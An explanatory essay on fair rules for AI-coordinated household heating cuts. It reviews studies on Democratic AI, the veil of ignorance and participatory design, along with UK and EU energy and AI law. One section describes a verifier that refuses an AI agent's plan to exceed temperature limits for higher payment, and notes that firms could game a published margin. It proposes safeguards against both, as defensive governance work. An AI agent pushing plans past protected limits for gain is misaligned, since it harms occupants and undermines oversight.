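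In *How to build a campfire?*, van Uffelen, ten Caat and colleagues (2026) describe a project in a Utrecht neighbourhood that was planning new heating. They first identified the questions of justice at stake, held a workshop with key stakeholders and explored citizens' values. Only then did they build an energy model and discuss its results with the stakeholders. People who went through this process might, for example, ask for a model that reports room temperatures as well as kilowatts. The researchers found the process useful for discussing technical and moral questions together, but they were judging their own design.

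### A rule trained to win votes

Users could also vote on how to share the proceeds. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained software to find a sharing rule that most people would vote for. In each round of their game, one of four players received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four received 10. Players chose how many coins to put in a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent and was then divided among the players under a sharing rule.

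The researchers began with three familiar rules. A *strict egalitarian* rule pays everyone the same. A *libertarian* rule pays players in proportion to the coins they put in. A *liberal egalitarian* rule pays players in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in, so nobody gains from having started with more. If the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the other three each put in all 4 of theirs, the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

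| Rule | Paid to the richer player | Paid to each poorer player | Richer player's coins afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player would have earned more by keeping all ten coins. In the experiment, richer players' contributions stayed flat under this rule while poorer players' rose, which left less to share. Under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions fell over time because people could free-ride on what others put in.

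To search for a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained an AI system to design a rule that would win votes from these simulated players. New players played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted between them. The chance that a group would play the final rounds under a rule equalled that rule's share of the group's votes.

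The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, though it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule when inequality was greatest. It also won 63.3 per cent of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. The AI's rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

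Another version of the AI learned from simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal funds, it paid mainly the poorer majority. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which hurt the poorer players too. The version trained on human behaviour was preferred by 57.2 per cent of people.

A liberal egalitarian rule would divide the street's £24 in proportion to the share of its own available power that each home supplied. The family at number 1 supplied all of its 10.4 kW, and the tenant supplied 80 per cent of the heater's 2 kW. The family would get £13.33 instead of £20.80, and the tenant £10.67 instead of £3.20. If the family then left the scheme, the tenant might end up with less than before.

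Cutting off people who contribute little would be much harsher on the street than in the game, where everyone had coins and could choose to share them. A parent with children to bathe or a person on an oxygen concentrator may have nothing to spare at six o'clock. The vote also favored poor people more than many real votes would, because they made up three quarters of each unequal group. On the street, a majority could easily outvote someone who depends on medical equipment. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest writing protections for minorities into the AI's objective. They present the method as a way to design policies, leaving people to decide whether to adopt them.

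Later work suggests that people prefer a rule they can understand. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained an AI system to hand out resources from a shared pool to players who could give some back. The system adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool and temporarily gave less to players who didn't reciprocate. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote an explainable rule that worked about as well as the AI system and was more popular with players.

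### Choosing a rule without knowing one's position

People who vote on a rule usually know whether it will help them. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when they don't know this, a condition Rawls called the *veil of ignorance*.

Across five studies, 2,508 people played a game in which they harvested trees alongside an AI assistant and three other players, who were really bots. Some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose whether the assistant should help players in the best fields, to collect as many trees as possible, or help the most disadvantaged players. In the control half of the design, participants learned which field they had before choosing, while the rest chose before they knew.

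In four of the studies, people who chose before knowing their field were more likely to help the worst-off than people who already knew it. In the second study, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. If half the people who knew their field had chosen to help the worst-off, about 72 per cent of the others would have done so.

Participants were also more likely to keep to choices they had made without knowing their field. Weidinger and colleagues later gave them a new field and asked what they would choose next time. Some had chosen to help the worst-off, had benefited from it, and would now lose by it. Among this group in the second study, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known. This second choice was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to it.

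Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about how people behind the veil would treat risk, but participants' attitudes to risk explained little of what they chose. In the first study, these attitudes accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices made without knowledge of the field, while mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent. However, participants explained their choices after the harvest, and some may have cited fairness because it sounded respectable when they had chosen for other reasons.

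The fifth study showed participants the same charts but replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and it found no reliable effect on choices. Households might therefore think less about fairness if an aggregator asked them to choose between two tables of kilowatts than if it explained in words who would be cold.

Participants could choose only between the two extremes. An earlier experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer also let 34 groups of five students choose the highest average income with either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on inequality. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes this design and adapts it for AI agents. According to Weidinger and colleagues, the earlier research found support for combining a minimum with a high average. On the street, this could mean setting a minimum room temperature and then buying the cheapest flexibility.

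An aggregator can't make the family forget that it owns a battery, but it could ask people to choose rules for a street they don't live on, or rules that will last ten years, during which anyone might fall ill or lose a job. Their choices might still differ from those made in the game. Gabriel, who proposed using the veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI, expects people to choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system with a public function.

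### Choosing categories and data

Before anyone votes, somebody decides what the options are and how to classify the people affected. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that people need *procedural standing*, meaning the ability to influence, contest or revise these decisions as well as supply data.

One of Mushkani's examples is a two-year project with thirty community organisations to make AI-generated images of public spaces more inclusive. Participants produced 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project collected 37,710 comparisons between images and used majority votes to turn them into training targets. People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons remained neutral. A neutral answer could mean that two images were equally good, that they showed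 too little to judge, or that people disagreed. Training on pairs requires a winner in each pair, so it loses these distinctions.

One could reply that software can't use 634 criteria. Mushkani accepts simplification if the system has a limited purpose, its designers explain their choices and record dissent, and the people affected can appeal or ask for changes. For example, the aggregator's category "unresponsive" might include a busy parent, a person on an oxygen concentrator and household number 4. These people need a way to have the category split up, because a survey about how to treat unresponsive homes would not help them much.

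Ofgem is considering categories that could directly change what British households pay. Its price cap limits what suppliers can charge customers on default tariffs. In March 2026, Ofgem asked how to adapt the cap to half-hourly settlement, including at least one version for time-of-use prices (*Energy price cap*, 2026). It also asked whether the cap should reflect differences in what it costs to serve each group of customers. Energy UK (2026), the suppliers' trade body, replied that the cap should reflect costs, support investment and leave companies free to innovate.

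A further call for input concerns the method for setting time-of-use caps, which affects about 3 million households. Cole (2026), in *A smarter energy price cap must also be a fairer one*, sets out the response of the Centre for Sustainable Energy, a British charity. Of Ofgem's three options, the charity prefers a "type-of-use" cap, under which households with electric cars or heat pumps, for example, could have their own caps. It attaches five requests:

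1. Add fairness to the criteria for judging any change.
2. Explicitly assess the effect on homes with night storage heaters and on Economy 7, an older tariff with day and night rates.
3. Be open about how Ofgem divides customers into groups.
4. Monitor what happens to people's bills.
5. Consider a guarantee that nobody on a default time-of-use tariff pays more than on a default single-rate tariff.

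The third request would let people challenge the categories, and the fifth would limit the harm if the categories were wrong. But under the guarantee, if a household's evening use costs £1,300 a year to serve and the single rate brings in £1,200, somebody else has to pay the other £100. Ofgem does not have to accept any of the requests, so their effect is uncertain.

### Paying people to argue about the weights

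Few households have the time or knowledge to answer such a consultation. In the United States, state commissions approve many electricity prices in hearings that resemble court cases, and most states have a public office that argues for consumers. A time-of-use tariff effectively gives weight to different households, because it sets how much each pays for power at six in the evening. The consumer office can demand the utility's calculations for such a tariff, question its witnesses and propose a different one.

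California also has utilities pay outside groups, known as *intervenors*, to take part. A group can recover reasonable costs if participating would cause it significant financial hardship and it contributes substantially to the decision. The utility then recovers the money from its customers. Suppose an expert costs $50,000 and could save 100,000 customers $5 each. No single customer would spend $50,000 to save $5, but if they all share the expense, each pays only 50 cents.

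A group makes a substantial contribution only if the commission adopts at least part of its argument, so every award indicates some influence. It's harder to tell how much, since the commission might have reached the same decision anyway. Groups get paid only after the decision, which favours established organisations that can afford to wait. A tenants' group with no savings might need an advance. The same arrangement could help users challenge a coordinator's weights, but only if the aggregator had to disclose them.

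### Limits that a payment cannot buy

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes that some rules be protected from change by ordinary bargains. Its example is a hypothetical summer afternoon in an office building, where AI agents represent the electricity grid, the building's operator, its tenants and its carbon account. A separate program, the verifier, checks every plan before it can reach the cooling system.

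The tenants have agreed to temperatures between 21 and 26 °C. Their agent may accept up to 27 °C for payment, but no payment can raise the 28 °C ceiling. The agents also can't sell exceptions to the cooling plant's safety limits, the building's maximum power draw or its carbon account. The ceiling protects people who aren't part of the bargain, including those unusually vulnerable to heat.

At 13:20 the grid's agent asks for a 120 kW cut between 14:00 and 16:00. The operator's agent offers 150 kW, because a larger cut earns more. The verifier predicts room temperatures with a margin of error of 1.2 °C. It compares the central prediction with the 27 °C limit, but adds 1.2 °C to the prediction before comparing it with the ceiling.

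| | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in demand | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Change to cooling | Chilled water 3 °C warmer | 2 °C warmer, after cooling the rooms early |
| Predicted peak temperature | 27.5 °C | 26.7 °C |
| Peak plus margin of error | 28.7 °C | 27.9 °C |
| Decision | Refused | Accepted |

Because of the margin, a predicted temperature above 26.8 °C could break the ceiling, so the tenants can sell only 0.8 °C of the extra degree. Ghoroghi says that margins in real buildings are commonly larger. With a margin of 2 °C, the tenants could sell none of it.

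A minimum home temperature would work the same way. With a minimum of 18 °C and a margin of 1.2 °C, a coordinator could not plan to let a room fall below 19.2 °C. Homes whose temperatures are harder to predict would need wider margins, so their residents would have less flexibility to sell. Better sensors or insulation could therefore increase what poorer households earn without lowering the minimum.

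Ghoroghi would make a rule hard to change if leaving it to the people present could, at worst, do more harm than rigidity and delay. Changing such a rule would require notice, human approval and the consent of every class of party. These requirements protect a good temperature floor, but they could also protect a bad rule. If a coordinator's constitution allowed past overrides to determine whose heating to cut, people like the couple at number 2 could block the rule's repeal. The initial choice of rules therefore matters a great deal, and Ghoroghi treats its legitimacy as an open problem. The scheme is a research proposal, and the afternoon is an illustration rather than a trial.

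### Overrides, appeals and audits

An override is the quickest protection because a person who feels cold can use it at once. But on the street, it only moved the heating cut from the couple to the tenant. A coordinator could keep the override but stop using past overrides to choose whose heating to cut next. It could also ask before each cut whether the household objects, so that protection depends less on how confident people are with an app.

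An appeal comes later and can examine the rule as well as the decision. In Ghoroghi's proposal, people at an independent body hear appeals and use the verifier's record of past errors as evidence. Thermometers show how cold a room became after the software allowed a cut, but when it refused one, the body has to rerun the event on a more detailed model because nobody can measure what would have happened. Compensation can make up for a sale an operator wrongly lost, but it can't undo the cold a tenant has already endured, so Ghoroghi puts most of the protection for occupants in the limits themselves.

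British households already have a way to pursue some complaints. Ofgem's *Complain about your energy supplier* covers suppliers and network operators, but an aggregator may be neither. A customer of two companies also may not know which company's software turned down the heater.

An audit doesn't depend on anyone complaining, so it could do more for people like the tenant. Ghoroghi proposes a permanent log of every request, consent, refusal and measured result, open to everyone bound by the rules. Counting the heating cuts per home on the street would show that the tenant took every one. The count would miss number 4, because the software never made a decision about that home, so an auditor would also need a list of the homes that the scheme could have included.

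Publishing the exact margin of error can let companies design plans that only just pass. Ghoroghi suggests publishing the procedure for setting the margin instead of a fixed number, limiting how often a company can resubmit a plan, and penalising companies whose results are persistently worse than predicted.

### What British and EU law requires

The EU's Electricity Directive of 2019 lets customers sign up with an aggregator independently of their supplier. The aggregator must explain the contract terms, and customers can request their demand-response data free of charge at least once every billing period. Households must also have a way to settle disputes out of court, but none of these rights gives customers a say in the software's objective.

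The EU's AI Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. High-risk systems include AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity or heating. Ghoroghi thinks a verifier that controls heating and grid flexibility could fall into this class. A program that only moves car charging to cheaper hours may not count as a safety component. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

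The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but not when the AI is used in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. So even if the coordinator were high-risk, the tenant could not use this right to ask why the software chose their heater. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Offering a poor tenant £3.20 for a cold evening would probably not break this ban by itself.

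Data protection law may help more. In the EU and Britain, people can contest certain decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, and ask for a person to review them. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. A two-hour heating cut might not qualify, but repeated cuts to a sick person's home over a winter would be more likely to.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on more specific rules. Licensed energy suppliers must treat household customers fairly and keep a register of those who need extra help. An aggregator that isn't a supplier doesn't hold that licence, but the Energy Act 2023 lets the government require companies that control household equipment to be licensed. Regulations from 2021 already require new home chargers for electric cars to let their owners override a company's control, but they don't cover the tenant's heater.

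The Equality Act 2010 also applies to companies that provide services. A rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage without good reason, so a person with a lung condition could have grounds to challenge the override rule. Poverty is not a protected characteristic under the Act, so a tenant who is poor but healthy might have no claim over the same cold room.

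### Turnout, power and delay

People with time and confidence will be overrepresented in any vote or consultation. Organisers can reduce this bias by inviting people at random, paying them and following up with those who don't reply.

Even if everyone votes, the result may give too little weight to those who bear the harm. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) examines false consensus, the mistaken belief that other people share one's own view, in a study of 987 Americans. Some imagined applying for a welfare benefit, and others imagined someone else in their city applying. They rated whether a public servant or an AI program should handle the claim when the AI was faster but wrongly rejected more people. The paper concludes that false consensus can bias such AI systems against vulnerable people. For heating cuts, an aggregator could separately ask people who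 depend on electric heating and require their agreement as well as a majority's. But a small group with a veto can also block changes that others badly need.

A more serious objection is that people may take part and change nothing. Van Uffelen and colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which organisers justify a decision just by pointing out that stakeholders were involved. They add that even a sincere process can't establish what is just by adding up people's preferences, since some preferences rest on false information or self-interest, and some of those affected are absent. These problems are a good reason to combine participation with fixed protections, but they don't make participation worthless. Players in the Democratic AI experiment had real power because their votes changed the rule they played under. Whoever runs an aggregator could give users similar power by promising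 before a vote to adopt whichever of several safe rules wins. If they want only advice, they should say so and publish their reasons for rejecting any of it.

Participation also takes time. Ofgem's March call for input stayed open for six weeks, while the grid contract in Ghoroghi's example allows 60 seconds to accept or refuse a request, which is too short to consult the street's residents before each heating cut. People can agree in the summer on rules that software applies within seconds in the winter, as long as they can correct the rules when something goes wrong. If an audit in December found that one home had taken every cut, the aggregator could rotate the cuts at once and let users decide the permanent rule in the spring.
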